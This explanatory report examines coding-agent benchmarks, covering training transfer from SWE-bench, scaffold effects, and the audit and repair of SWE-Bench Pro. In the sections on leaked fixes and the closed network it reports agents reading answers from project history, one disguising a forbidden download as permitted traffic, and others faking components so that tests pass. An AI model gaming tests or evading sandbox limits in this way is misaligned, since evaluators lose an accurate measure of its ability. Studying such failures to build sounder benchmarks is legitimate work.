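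The paired error can be smaller when two models mostly solve the same items. At writing methods, the base model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B solved 230 items, the trained SWE-agent-LM-32B solved 239, and both solved 213. The trained model therefore failed 17 items that the base model had solved and solved 26 that it had failed, which gives a standard error of √43 / 359, or 1.8 points. The net gain of 2.5 points could still be luck, but with a similar overlap Skywork-SWE's gain of 4.7 points would probably not be. The six small gains at writing may thus reflect some real transfer, but they are not independent, because four of them use the same base score. If that score was low by chance, all four gains are overstated.

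Two of the seven checkpoints, SWE-agent-LM-7B and OpenHands LM, account for 87% of the net decline on the Django tasks. The other five lost an average of only 1.6 points per task. The evidence shows that these five gained little outside SWE-bench and got somewhat worse at repair, but it doesn't show a general decline in programming.

### Training on one Django task at a time

The public checkpoints differ in their training data and methods, so the researchers ran a more controlled experiment. They fine-tuned two Qwen2.5-Coder models on each of the three Django tasks separately, using the 3,180 training methods, and tested all six results on everything. These are the changes from the base model, in points:

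| Model and training task | Writing | Completing | Repairing | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32B, writing | +7.0 | −5.6 | −4.5 | −5.3 |
| 32B, completing | +2.0 | +14.5 | −22.8 | −2.9 |
| 32B, repairing | +5.0 | −3.4 | +8.9 | −2.6 |
| 7B, writing | +5.3 | −0.8 | −2.0 | +1.2 |
| 7B, completing | −33.2 | +13.1 | −16.4 | −0.3 |
| 7B, repairing | +2.8 | +0.3 | +23.1 | −0.3 |

All six models improved at the task they had trained on, by 5 to 23 points. In the 18 comparisons on other tasks, scores rose in 5 and fell in 13. A developer who tested only the trained task could easily have mistaken the gains for better programming overall.

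This clearly demonstrates benchmark fit, because the code, the test methods and the training recipe stayed the same and only the form of the task changed. Training on completion hurt performance on the other tasks most. A model that has learned to continue a method from the middle tends to do the same when asked for a whole method, and Shibaev and colleagues attribute the smaller model's collapse to such overfitting. Training on repair did not clearly hurt performance on the other tasks, and both repair models became somewhat better at writing methods. A repair answer is also a complete method, so the two tasks share an output format.

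The experiment is weaker evidence about training on issues in general, because the team used one standard setup, with three passes over a few thousand short examples, and didn't try to tune it. A developer who mixed the three tasks, or added ordinary programming exercises, might have kept the gains without the losses.

### Format, tools and programming skill

A checkpoint trained on trajectories has learned to issue commands, read the results and edit files, but the Django tasks require a single block of code in a fixed format. SWE-agent-LM-7B, one such checkpoint, answered in a form the grader couldn't run on 113 of the 190 methods that its base model had written correctly, typically because it wrapped the code in the tags that an agent uses. This would inconvenience a programmer who needs the function, but it doesn't show that the model had lost the ability to write it.

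The paper attributes only about half the losses to format. Across the seven checkpoints, 47.2% of the items that went from right to wrong failed because of formatting or indentation, and 52.8% failed because of other errors, such as code that ran but gave the wrong result. The second figure overstates the loss of skill, because any two models will disagree on some items and the count includes ordinary losses offset by gains elsewhere. SWE-agent-LM-32B, for example, lost 17 items but gained 26. Better evidence that format isn't the full explanation is that most checkpoints followed the format well and still didn't improve.

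The researchers also put two checkpoints and their base models into SWE-agent, the scaffold for which the checkpoints had been trained. There the models had to write the same methods but received only the path of the file, not its contents, and had ten steps to finish:

| Model | No scaffold | SWE-agent, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 52.9% | 0.0% |
| SWE-agent-LM-7B | 5.9% | 24.5% |
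| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 64.1% | 8.6% |
| SWE-agent-LM-32B | 66.6% | 39.6% |

In the scaffold, the larger checkpoint led its base model by 31 points on a task it had not trained for, almost as much as its 33-point gain on SWE-bench. Without the scaffold, its lead was 2.5 points. The base model could evidently write most of the methods already but lacked the ability to work through the tools. With 75 steps instead of ten, the checkpoint reached 63.5%, about what the base model scored with the file in its prompt. The paper interprets this as further evidence against transfer, since the scaffold added nothing over a plain prompt. But the base model was not tested with 75 steps, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the checkpoint's lead would have remained.

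The same explanation could account for much of the original gain on SWE-bench. In *Hybrid-Gym*, Xie, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on four kinds of exercise, none of which involved fixing an issue. In one, the model had to find a function from a description and add a comment to it. In another, it had to find the code responsible for an issue and write a plan. The model's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 7.0% to 32.4%, close to the 34.4% of R2EGym-32B-Agent, which had trained on issues. It avoided getting stuck repeating the same action in 98% of runs, up from 71%.

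When Xie and colleagues changed the function-finding exercise so that the model gave its plan in a message instead of writing it into the file, the benefit for SWE-bench collapsed. Practice on LiveCodeBench problems, wrapped in a dummy project so that the model could use the same tools, also transferred poorly. The model apparently benefited from practice in searching a real codebase and editing its files.

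Using the tools is a real skill, but it is narrower than what people usually mean when they say a model is better at coding. A stronger base model may already know how to use the tools.

### The same training, tested inside a scaffold

If the missing scaffold were the whole problem, models trained to fix issues should do well on other tasks where they can work as agents. Zhu, Gandhi and Neubig (2025) tested this in *Training Versatile Coding Agents in Synthetic Environments* with two other benchmarks: SWT-Bench, where the agent writes a test that reproduces a reported bug, and Commit-0, where it rebuilds a library from its initial state. Xie and colleagues later published a fuller comparison that includes models trained on the R2E-Gym and SWE-smith collections of issues. These models have the same SWE-bench scores as four of the checkpoints in the Django study.

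For the 32-billion-parameter models, the results were as follows:

| Training data | SWE-bench Verified | SWT-Bench Lite | Commit-0 Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 7.0% | 9.4% | 8.3% |
| R2E-Gym | 34.4% | 3.3% | 11.6% |
| SWE-smith | 40.2% | 13.8% | 12.4% |

Both models improved at building libraries, and so did the 7-billion-parameter versions, including the SWE-smith model, whose counterpart had collapsed on the Django tasks. At writing tests, one of the larger models improved and the other lost about two thirds of its score. So some skill carries over when the model can work the way it was trained to, but the gains of 3 to 4 points are small compared with the 27 and 33 points on SWE-bench. They are also uncertain, because Zhu and colleagues had measured the SWE-smith model's gain on Commit-0 at only 0.9 points.

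These results support a weaker version of the Django study's conclusion. Training models to fix issues can help with other agent work, but a large gain on SWE-bench poorly predicts how much, or even whether, it helps.

### Reinforcement learning as a partial exception

DeepSWE-Preview was the only checkpoint in the Django study that improved more often than it declined. Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025) describes training the model only with reinforcement learning, on 4,500 R2E-Gym tasks that excluded every project in SWE-bench Verified. The model's developers report that its score on that benchmark rose from 23% to 42%.

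None of DeepSWE-Preview's four score changes in the Django study is clearly larger than chance would produce. The largest, 4.5 points at repair, amounts to 16 methods. The results are therefore stronger evidence that a model can learn to fix issues without getting worse at other tasks than that it gets better at them. Reinforcement learning may explain the lack of a clear decline, because a model trained this way is less likely to pick up another model's habits. But DeepSWE-Preview's base model, Qwen3-32B, was also newer and stronger than the other base models, and one checkpoint isn't enough to separate the two explanations.

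*SWE-RL* (2025) compares the two methods more closely. It trained one version of Llama-3.3-70B by reinforcement learning on issues and another by supervised fine-tuning on examples derived from the same pull requests, mixed with general data. It first gave each model the right files and asked for a single edit. The base model used the correct edit format only 12.2% of the time and solved 5.4% of the tasks. After reinforcement learning, it used the format 95.6% of the time and solved 34.8%.

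Much of that gain could come from better formatting. Dividing the second figure by the first shows that 44% of the base model's correctly formatted edits solved the task, compared with 36% after training. This drop doesn't mean that training made the model worse at repairs, because the base model probably got the format right mostly on easier tasks. But the rise from 5.4% to 34.8% is a poor measure of how much its repairs improved. The fine-tuned version got the format right just as often and solved 29.6%, so reinforcement learning seems to have added about five points that formatting doesn't explain.

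On other tasks, the reinforcement-trained version held level or improved, while the fine-tuned one declined on several:

| Benchmark | Base model | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ (short functions) | 76.2 | 73.2 | 79.9 |
| BigCodeBench-Hard (using libraries, completion) | 29.1 | 24.3 | 29.1 |
| CRUXEval (predicting a program's output) | 61.9 | 75.1 | 75.5 |
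| MATH, strict answer format | 63.2 | 54.0 | 73.7 |
| MATH, lenient answer format | 70.9 | 71.7 | 73.7 |

The results favor reinforcement learning, but they are weak evidence of new programming skill. The gain on HumanEval+ is six problems out of 164, both methods did equally well on CRUXEval, and most of the large difference in mathematics disappears when the grader accepts answers in another format.

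The strongest evidence that such training can transfer comes from a more recent paper, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen's *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026). They started with Kimi K2.7 Code, a much larger model with a trillion parameters that already solved 60% of SWE-Bench Pro, and trained it by reinforcement learning on 1,000 repository tasks and 700 command-line tasks, all written by experts. The reward was the share of requested checks that passed, but a repository task received zero if the model broke any existing behavior. A solution that met 3 of 12 checks scored 0.25, while one that met all 12 but broke one old test scored zero.

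The trained model scored higher on all six outside benchmarks. Its score rose from 60.1% to 64.8% on SWE-Bench Pro, and from 31.0% to 43.4% on DeepSWE, a benchmark of new features that is unrelated to DeepSWE-Preview. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, using a scaffold it had not trained with, its score rose from 67.4% to 82.0%. Four of the benchmarks came out after the team had collected its training data, so their tasks are unlikely to have leaked into that data. The pooled gain on these newer benchmarks was statistically significant.

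Mehta and colleagues suggest that the model learned to finish its work. In one task with 20 requirements, the original model built nearly the whole feature but put two functions in the wrong place, so it failed 16 of 137 tests. The trained model passed all 137. The original model's median failed attempt at DeepSWE passed 86% of the tests for the new feature, so a little more care could turn many failures into successes. However, the detailed examples come only from tasks that the trained model newly solved, so they don't show how often it made such mistakes on other tasks.

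The study comes from Surge AI, which supplies training data and was testing its own tasks. Surge ran each benchmark once and took the Terminal-Bench 2.1 baseline from another organization. A second unfamiliar scaffold adds little support, since the number of solved tasks there rose from one to five out of 20. All six benchmarks ask an agent to build or fix something by typing commands, so the result shows transfer to harder, longer and newer work of that kind. It doesn't contradict the Django study, which tested models on a different kind of work from their training.

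### What a fair transfer test would contain

These experiments each leave out something that another one includes. A developer who wants to show that a new checkpoint programs better, and not just that it scores better, could combine their strengths:

- Test the base model and the checkpoint under the same conditions, in the scaffold used for training, in an unfamiliar one, and without any scaffold where the task allows it. A single scaffold can mislead. Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, found one in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet had its best result on SWE-bench Verified, 53%, while GPT-4o scored 26%, well below the 38% to 39% it reached in two others.
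- Give both models the same short practice in the answer format before testing, and report unreadable answers separately from wrong ones.
- Include different kinds of work, such as writing tests, answering questions about a codebase, restructuring code and writing functions from a description, in projects and languages that were not in the training data. Moving only to new languages isn't enough. *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO* (2026) reports that a model trained only on Python issues solved 44.1% of issues in other languages, which is useful to know but is still issue fixing.
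- Use enough tasks to detect a plausible gain. At a pass rate of 60%, a 95% margin of 3 points takes about 1,000 tasks, nearly three times as many as each Django test had. Publishing the result for every task lets others make a paired comparison.
- Choose the benchmarks and the checkpoint before seeing any scores. Mehta and colleagues fixed the final checkpoint in advance and tuned no settings on the benchmarks.

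If the checkpoint leads only in its own scaffold, it has mainly learned to use that scaffold. If it leads in several scaffolds but only on issues, that suggests it has become better at fixing issues. Gains on most kinds of work, with and without tools, would justify the broader claim.

### Rankings of general models

The Django study also compared general models. Qwen3-32B scored higher than Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on SWE-bench Verified (23.0% to 7.0%) but lower at completing methods (43.5% to 60.2%). The gap is too large to be chance, but it is a single reversal, and Shibaev and colleagues call it suggestive rather than definitive. The completion task may also be an odd measure, because Qwen2.5-Coder-32B beat two much stronger commercial models on it, Gemini 2.5 Pro (51.3%) and Claude Haiku 4.5 (58.8%), which were both far ahead at writing and repairing methods. A specialized coding model may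 simply have had more training in continuing code from the exact middle of a method without repeating any of it.

Wider comparisons confirm that short problems and repository tasks can rank models differently. *Before They Can Solve* (2026) compared ten models' scores on several older benchmarks with their scores on SWE-bench Verified after further training. The rank correlation was 0.09 for MBPP and −0.39 for HumanEval. With only ten models, neither differs reliably from zero, so these benchmarks didn't help predict the models' order on SWE-bench Verified. The correlation was much higher, at 0.83, for RepoBench, which tests code completion within a project.

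*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash ranks third on DeepSWE but sixth of seven on a new set of expert-written tasks. Third place means little here, because the top four models on DeepSWE are within 0.9 points of one another, or about one task. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) makes the same point about the top entries on the SWE-bench leaderboard, which can no longer be reliably ranked. The spread in scores is more informative than the change in rank, since the same four models are 34.8 points apart from top to bottom on the new tasks. The two sets also differ in grading and scaffold, but a buyer who saw only the DeepSWE scores would have thought these models interchangeable.

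### What follows for frontier models

The Django study can't show whether training on issues makes a frontier model better at other programming. It included eight commercial models only to check that the tasks were solvable, and it had no versions from before their post-training for comparison. Frontier developers also train on many kinds of task at once, while the public checkpoints were trained mostly on one. The checkpoints' base models were weak at agent work, so they could gain a lot just by learning to use the tools, whereas a model that already uses them well has to gain points in some other way. The larger of the two SWE-agent checkpoints also kept its ability to answer in the plain format, while the smaller one lost it, which suggests that the worst side effects may shrink as models grow.

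The commercial models' results suggest that progress has been broad. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 88% of the writing tasks, 77% of the completions and 78% of the repairs, far above any of the open models. But progress was uneven. Gemini 3 Pro scored 27 points higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro at completing methods but 7 points lower at repairing them. Someone who mainly wants code repaired would miss that decline if they saw only the average of the three tasks, which would show a healthy improvement.

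Shibaev and colleagues therefore want benchmark suites that cover many kinds of work and report a profile of scores instead of one number. Their draft list of abilities includes planning, documentation, testing, code review, security and moving a project to a new library version. They stress that two of them drew it up in discussion and that nobody should use it as it stands. Deciding which abilities matter, and whether two tests measure the same one, would take the kind of research psychologists do for intelligence tests. They also want grants and conference tracks that reward people for maintaining benchmarks, since most of the credit now goes to releasing new ones.

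*SWE Atlas* (2026) covers some coding tasks other than fixing issues. Its 284 tasks are in three separate groups, for answering questions about a codebase, writing tests and restructuring code. But Berndt, Ralph and colleagues (2026) found in *Construct Validity of Coding Benchmarks for LLM-based Agentic Coding Tools* that such coverage is still unusual. They examined the coding benchmarks in the reports for Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon. Of the eight with enough documentation to analyze, only two come with an explicit statement of what ability they measure, and five provide only a pass rate.

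A suite would not end the pressure to train for the test, because developers could train models for every task in it, as they did for SWE-bench. The six fine-tuned Django models show how quickly a score rises with a few thousand examples. Broad training would at least be more useful than narrow training, because a model trained for ten kinds of work is probably better at all ten. For people choosing a model now, JetBrains Research recommends trying several on their own daily tasks, which may be more useful to them than a careful benchmark of work they don't do.

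## SWE-Bench Pro: replacement, audit and repair

When OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement. It withdrew the recommendation on 8 July, after its own audit found that about 30% of the new benchmark's tasks were broken. By October, Scale AI, the data company that built SWE-Bench Pro, had helped publish a repaired version, and the best model solved 99.4% of its tasks.

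### Larger changes and private tasks

Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) built *SWE-Bench Pro* to fix two weaknesses of SWE-bench Verified. Its code was probably in the models' training data, and many of its tasks were tiny. In 161 of the 500, the human fix changes only one or two lines. SWE-Bench Pro leaves out such small edits, and its human fixes change an average of 107 lines across four files. The tasks are in Python, Go, JavaScript and TypeScript. No project supplies more than 100 of them, so a model can't get half its score from one codebase, as it could from Django in SWE-bench Verified.

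The benchmark has 1,865 tasks in three groups:

- The public set has 731 tasks from 11 open-source projects. Anyone can download it, and most published scores refer to it.
- The commercial set has 276 tasks from the private code of 18 startups. Scale AI publishes models' scores on it but not the tasks.
- The held-out set has 858 tasks from 12 other open-source projects. Scale AI keeps it private to check later whether models have been fitted to the public set.

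All the open-source projects use copyleft licenses, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to release its code on the same terms. Deng and colleagues expected this legal risk to keep the code out of commercial training data. But a license doesn't stop people from training on code they can download, and Anthropic later found signs of memorized fixes in this benchmark too.

Deng and colleagues also tried to prevent unfair tests. Their reviewers rewrote each issue and added a list of requirements based on what the hidden tests check. If the tests call a function by name, the instructions include that name, which would have prevented the `get_annotation` problem in SWE-bench Verified. The team conceded that a correct solution might still fail the tests, and that the added detail might make the tasks too prescriptive.

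### A rise of 57 points

At the launch in September 2025, GPT-5 had the highest score, 23.3%. Eight months later, OpenAI reports, the best score was 80.3%.

Part of this rise came from looser limits on the test runs. Scale AI says its launch runs allowed each model only $2 and 50 turns per task. Most of the later runs on the company's leaderboard, Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, had no cost limit and allowed up to 250 turns. GPT-5 scores 41.8% there, and Claude Sonnet 4 scores 42.7%, up from 17.6% at launch. So about 18 of the 57 points could have come from a model that already existed at launch.

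Scaffolds also reversed a ranking. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, tested several models with the same bare command-line scaffold. In its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, GPT-5.4 scored 50.5% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 56.7%, while their developers had reported 57.7% and 53.4%, respectively. GPT-5.4 is therefore about 4 points ahead in the developers' figures but 6 points behind with the bare scaffold. With Codex, OpenAI's scaffold, GPT-5.4 reached 54.7% in the center's runs, and the smallest version of the model rose from 37.4% to 52.1%. The Codex scores are more relevant to someone who uses these models through Codex.

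### OpenAI's audit

OpenAI first used an automated filter to examine each public task's instructions and tests, along with models' attempts to solve it. The filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks, and OpenAI reviewed these in two ways. In one review, AI agents inspected the project's code, ran tests and studied how the attempts had failed. They repeated this several times for each task, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five experienced engineers examined each flagged task and found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%.

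The faults fell into four main types:

- Overly strict tests are the narrow tests of OpenAI's earlier audit.
- Underspecified instructions leave out behavior that the tests require and that a programmer couldn't reasonably infer.
- Misleading instructions contradict the tests or point to the wrong behavior.
- Low-coverage tests check too little, so an incomplete solution can pass.

In one task, the model has to turn the entries of a table of contents into text. The instructions specify the exact format, with one space before the first vertical bar. The hidden tests require two spaces, so a model that follows the instructions will fail.

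The engineers and the agents differed most on low-coverage tests. The engineers chose this as the most common fault for 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents for 4.1%. Such faults are easy to overlook because the solution passes the tests.

The 30% estimate could be too low, since neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter let through. It could also be too high, because people who know that a task has been flagged may be quicker to find fault with it. OpenAI tried to limit this bias by having the engineers form their own opinion before seeing the filter's analysis. Ganhotra (2026) points out in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that OpenAI did not publish its verdicts on individual tasks. Without those verdicts, outsiders can't check the estimate or recalculate old scores with the broken tasks removed.

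OpenAI attributes the faults to building benchmarks from pull requests. Programmers write the tests in a pull request to check one particular change, so the tests can reject other correct solutions, and much of what the programmers agreed on may be in discussions that the model isn't given. OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write new benchmarks specifically for testing models.

### Why broken tasks can raise or lower a score

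Overly strict tests and faulty instructions lower scores, while low-coverage tests raise them. The overall effect depends on how good the model is.

Datacurve, a company that was launching a competing benchmark, had estimated both kinds of error in May 2026. As VentureBeat reports, it picked 30 SWE-Bench Pro tasks at random, ran ten model configurations three times on each, and had a language model judge whether each patch really solved the problem. By that standard, the benchmark's tests rejected correct solutions 24% of the time and accepted wrong ones 8.5% of the time. If a model truly solves a share s of the tasks, its expected score is then

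score = 0.76 × s + 0.085 × (1 − s)

A model that truly solves 10% of the tasks would score about 15%, one that solves 50% would score 42%, and one that solves 80% would score 62.5%. The faults raise the scores of weak models and lower those of strong ones, and the two effects cancel out for a model that truly solves about 26%. They also narrow the gaps between models, so the real 30-point gap between the last two shrinks to about 20 points.

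A perfect model would score 76%, below the best model's 80.3%. The error rates are rough because they come from 30 tasks and a judge that can make mistakes. As on SWE-bench Verified, a model can also exceed such a limit by guessing, remembering or looking up the answer.

### Fixes copied during the test

Some models looked up the answers. The original containers (the isolated environments in which agents work) included the project's full history, including the later fix, and many test setups allowed internet access.

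*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), which describes the repaired version, reports that one frontier model copied the published fix word for word on 351 tasks that it solved. With access to GitHub blocked, the model still solved 237 of them, so copying a fix does not prove that a model needed it. The other 114 make up 15.6% of the benchmark, so copying may have raised this model's score by up to about 16 points. The effect may be smaller, because some of the 114 may be tasks that the model solves on some attempts and not on others.

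*SWE-Bench Pro Verified*, a separate repair published by Pujun Zheng and colleagues in September 2026, allows a better estimate of how many results changed by chance. According to Dan and colleagues, blocking the leaks turned 186 of one model's passes into failures and 15 of its failures into passes. Losing access to the answers can hardly help a model, so chance probably explains the 15 new passes and about 15 of the 186 new failures. That leaves roughly 170 tasks that the model had passed only because of the leaks, or about 23 percentage points if the comparison covered all 731 tasks.

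Some models did this more often than others, so the leaks distorted rankings too. Morph, a company that sells access to coding models, writes that Datacurve caught Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 reading the fix from the project history on more than 12% of the tasks it reviewed, but did not flag GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5. In a later trial with an open network, Dan and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 contacted code-sharing sites in 32 of 642 runs and downloaded the task's own project in 25.

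A programmer who finds an existing fix for a bug is right to use it. But most bugs that people want a model to repair don't have a published fix yet, so a model's success at finding existing fixes is a poor guide to how well it will repair those bugs.

### Repairing the tasks

SWE-Bench Pro V2 comes from Scale AI and Reflection AI, a company that develops models. Jeff Da was a lead researcher on both the original benchmark and the repair. Scale AI was therefore judging its own product and has an interest in keeping it in use, and the paper argues that the benchmark remains useful even though the best models have nearly solved it. But the team changed or removed two thirds of its own tasks and released the result of every run so that others can check the scores.

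The repair covers only the 731 public tasks. An early automated audit flagged 387 of them, and engineers revised these in batches until about 700 of the 731 passed. Two more audits then looked for remaining faults:

- In the artifact audit, an AI agent compared each task's instructions with its tests and gold patch without running any code, and a person reviewed what it found. This audit flagged 161 tasks.
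- In the failure audit, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 attempted every task in two scaffolds each. A language model then read the runs and judged whether the model or the task was to blame for each failure. This audit flagged 54 tasks, including 39 that the artifact audit had missed.

The two automated audits flagged 200 tasks in total, coincidentally the same number as in OpenAI's agent review. Twenty-three engineers, each working in a programming language they use professionally, spent 404 hours checking the flags, or about two hours per task. They rejected the flags on 45 tasks, including 26 where the audit had wrongly claimed that the instructions gave away the solution.

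The engineers required the instructions to state any behavior that the gold patch adds and a hidden test checks, but not how the gold patch implements it. They did not change tests to match the instructions. If a test was at fault, they set the task aside.

One repaired task requires the model to make Vuls, a security scanner, list the applications installed on a Mac. Two model configurations followed the original instructions and used the folder name, "Sample.app", when an application's name couldn't be read. The hidden test expects "Sample", because the gold patch removes the ".app" ending. The new instructions include this step.

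After such a repair, a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the gold patch wrote a solution from the new instructions alone. The team kept the repair only if this solution passed the hidden tests. This directly tests whether the instructions include everything a competent programmer needs. Zheng and colleagues instead checked their repairs with trial runs by models, which is weaker evidence because a model may pass by remembering the original fix.

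However, one successful solution doesn't show that every correct solution would pass. The check also can't detect tests that are too weak or instructions that reveal too much, since both make it easier for the second engineer to succeed. According to the paper's summary, every revised instruction went through this check, but the detailed account describes it only for the engineers' repairs and then mentions a final review that changed another 116 instructions.

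The final version has 642 tasks. The team repaired 391 of them and discarded 89 others:

| Main fault | Repaired | Discarded | Usual effect on scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests require something the instructions don't state | 119 | 22 | Lowers them |
| Instructions contradict the tests | 10 | 5 | Lowers them |
| Fault in the grading software or environment | 228 | 19 | Lowers them |
| Instructions give away the solution | 18 | 4 | Raises them |
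| Tests check too little | 1 | 33 | Raises them |
| Other | 15 | 6 | Varies |
| Total | 391 | 89 | |

The 480 repaired or discarded tasks are 66% of the original set, more than twice OpenAI's estimate of 30%. But in 223 of them the team changed only the grading files, for example to run just the relevant tests instead of the project's entire test suite. Excluding the grading and environment faults and the "other" row leaves 212 tasks, or 29% of the original set. That is close to OpenAI's estimate, but nobody can tell whether they are the same tasks without OpenAI's list.

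The team discarded nearly all the tasks with weak tests because its engineers did not write new tests for them. In one such task, the tests for a new cache covered only error cases, so a cache that never stored anything would have passed.

### A closed network and a fresh container

For V2, Dan and colleagues removed the fixes from the project histories and restricted the network so that a working agent can connect only to the model that runs it. *SWE-Bench Pro Verified* instead blocks a list of code-sharing sites, but the list can't cover every place where a fix might be found. In one V2 run, Gemini 3.8 Flash disguised a forbidden download as permitted traffic, and the system still blocked it.

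V2 also applies the submitted patch to a fresh copy of the container and runs the tests there. The original software ran them in the container where the agent had worked, so anything the agent had altered there could affect the result, even if it wasn't part of the patch.

Testing in a fresh container caught a few false successes. Agents that could not download a software component they needed sometimes made a fake one. Gemini faked a component or altered a stored one on three tasks, and Claude Opus 5 and Inkling, an open model, also faked components. All these attempts passed in the agent's own container but failed in the fresh one. Three tasks are worth half a point on the benchmark, which is more than the gap between the two best systems.

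A fake component inside the patch would carry over to the fresh container, so the team also searches the patches for signs of forgery. This search is less reliable than a design that makes forgery impossible.

### What 99.4% means

Dan and colleagues tested eleven systems, each a combination of a model, a scaffold and a setting for how much the model reasons. These are the results for eight of them:

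| Model | All 642 tasks | 95% interval | 51 hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.4% | 98.4–99.8% | 98.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 99.1% | 98.0–99.6% | 92.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0–98.5% | 88.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.9% | 95.2–98.0% | 90.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5% | 93.6–96.8% | 82.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 94.9% | 92.9–96.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.2% | 91.4–94.9% | 88.2% |
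| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 87.2% | 84.4–89.6% | 52.9% |

These scores are far higher than those on the original set, even for the same models. According to Morph's list of developers' own results, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 64.6% of the original 731 tasks, or about 472. Even if it had failed all 89 discarded tasks, removing them would have raised its score only to about 74%. The remaining 22 points of the increase must come from the repairs or from different test settings.

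The repairs clearly explain some of the rise in scores. The old grading software could not process certain correct patches, so it had marked 44 runs by Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3, an open model, as failures. The paper also examines 27 tasks with repaired instructions. Every configuration had failed 18 of these before the repair, and all the frontier systems now solve 15.

The repairs may also have made some tasks easier than intended. Most of the instructions that the team completed now state an exact value, text, order or function signature that the tests require. A fair test needs these details, but they leave less for the model to work out. The 99.4% is therefore strong evidence that a leading model can make a precisely described change to an established open-source project, but weaker evidence for jobs where the programmer must first find out what the customer wants. Deng and colleagues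 note that the benchmark doesn't cover system design, documentation or code review.

The failure audit could have favored Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, because it looked for faults in the tasks that these two models had failed. A task that wrongly failed another model's solution was less likely to be noticed. The advantage is probably small, since engineers checked each flag and Kimi K3, which played no part in that audit, scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol.

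Small gaps between the top models mean very little. Claude Opus 5 failed four tasks and Claude Fable 5.1 failed about six, and another run could easily reverse that order. Dan and colleagues agree that such gaps don't reflect differences in capability. The 12-point gap between Claude Opus 5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 is about 78 tasks, which is too large to be chance.

A score can also depend partly on speed, because each task has a 50-minute limit. Gemini 3.8 Flash reached the limit in 78 runs. The unfinished patch passed in 65 of them, but the other 13 account for over a third of the model's failures.

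### The 51 hard tasks

To separate the systems better, Dan and colleagues selected tasks that at least two of five model families had failed. Experts removed three of the 54 candidates. Scores on the remaining 51 range from 52.9% (27 tasks solved) to 98.0% (50 tasks solved).

GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash are only 2 points apart on all 642 tasks and about level on the 591 easier ones, but Astra solved 46 of the 51 hard tasks and Gemini solved only 30. The hard-task results are the more useful comparison for someone whose work is mainly difficult.

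Each of the 51 tasks is worth about 2 points, and a score of 90% has a standard error of about 4 points. GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3 differ by one task. Even the 6-point gap between the two leading Claude models is only three tasks, and the paper concludes that the hard set can't rank the top four systems.

How the team chose the tasks also affects how to interpret the scores, because a task that several models failed may be difficult or may have had unclear instructions. The team edited 39 of the 51 instructions after choosing the tasks, so some tasks may no longer be especially hard. The range also depends on which models' failures counted in the selection, since another group of models would have produced a somewhat different set.

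### The effect of the scaffold

Dan and colleagues also ran three open models in three scaffolds on all 642 tasks. Mini-swe-agent gives the model only a command line. The other two, Pi and OpenCode, add special tools for reading, searching and editing files.

| Model | mini-swe-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% |

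The scaffold hardly changed the scores of the two stronger models. Of their six pairs of results, only Kimi K3's scores with Pi and OpenCode differ by more than chance would explain, with a gap of 1.7 points. Inkling's score varied by 7.5 points across scaffolds. The scaffold had a larger effect on token use. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task with Pi and 2.6 million with mini-swe-agent.

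This seems to conflict with the Center for AI Safety's results on the original benchmark, where changing the scaffold moved GPT-5's score by as much as 25 points. One reason may be that newer models depend less on their tools. Another is that a model that solves 96% of the tasks has little room to improve, so the V2 study can't show whether scaffolds would matter more on harder tasks. The study also graded these runs in the agents' own containers, without the fresh-container check.

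### Memory from training

A model without network access can't look up a fix, but it can still remember one. The public projects and their fixes are older than the tested models, and Dan and colleagues list memorization as a limitation that their safeguards don't address. They did not measure how much of the 99.4% depends on memorization.

Anthropic checked its Claude Mythos Preview model for memorized fixes on the original 731 tasks and two related benchmarks. An AI auditor compared each patch with the gold patch and estimated the probability that the model had memorized it. The auditor looked for signs such as identical code where other solutions were possible, and ignored similarities that any competent programmer would produce. A second check looked for copied comments. If either check flagged an attempt by any of the tested models, Anthropic removed the task for all of them.

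Anthropic found signs of memorization in all three benchmarks. In one case, the model had built and tested its own solution before it seemed to recall the published one, with exactly the same helper functions. At Anthropic's main setting, the check removed 8% to 15% of each benchmark, and the model's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 points. On SWE-Bench Pro, at least 20.9 points of the 24.4-point lead remained.

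This is reasonable evidence that memorized fixes don't explain most of the improvement between those two models. It is weaker evidence about how much memorization contributes to a single score, because the check finds only solutions that look like the gold patch. A model that has memorized which file to change, or which unusual case the tests cover, could write different code that the check would miss. Anthropic notes that its results are consistent with Claude Mythos Preview having memorized some of the harder tasks, which the older models could not solve on their own.

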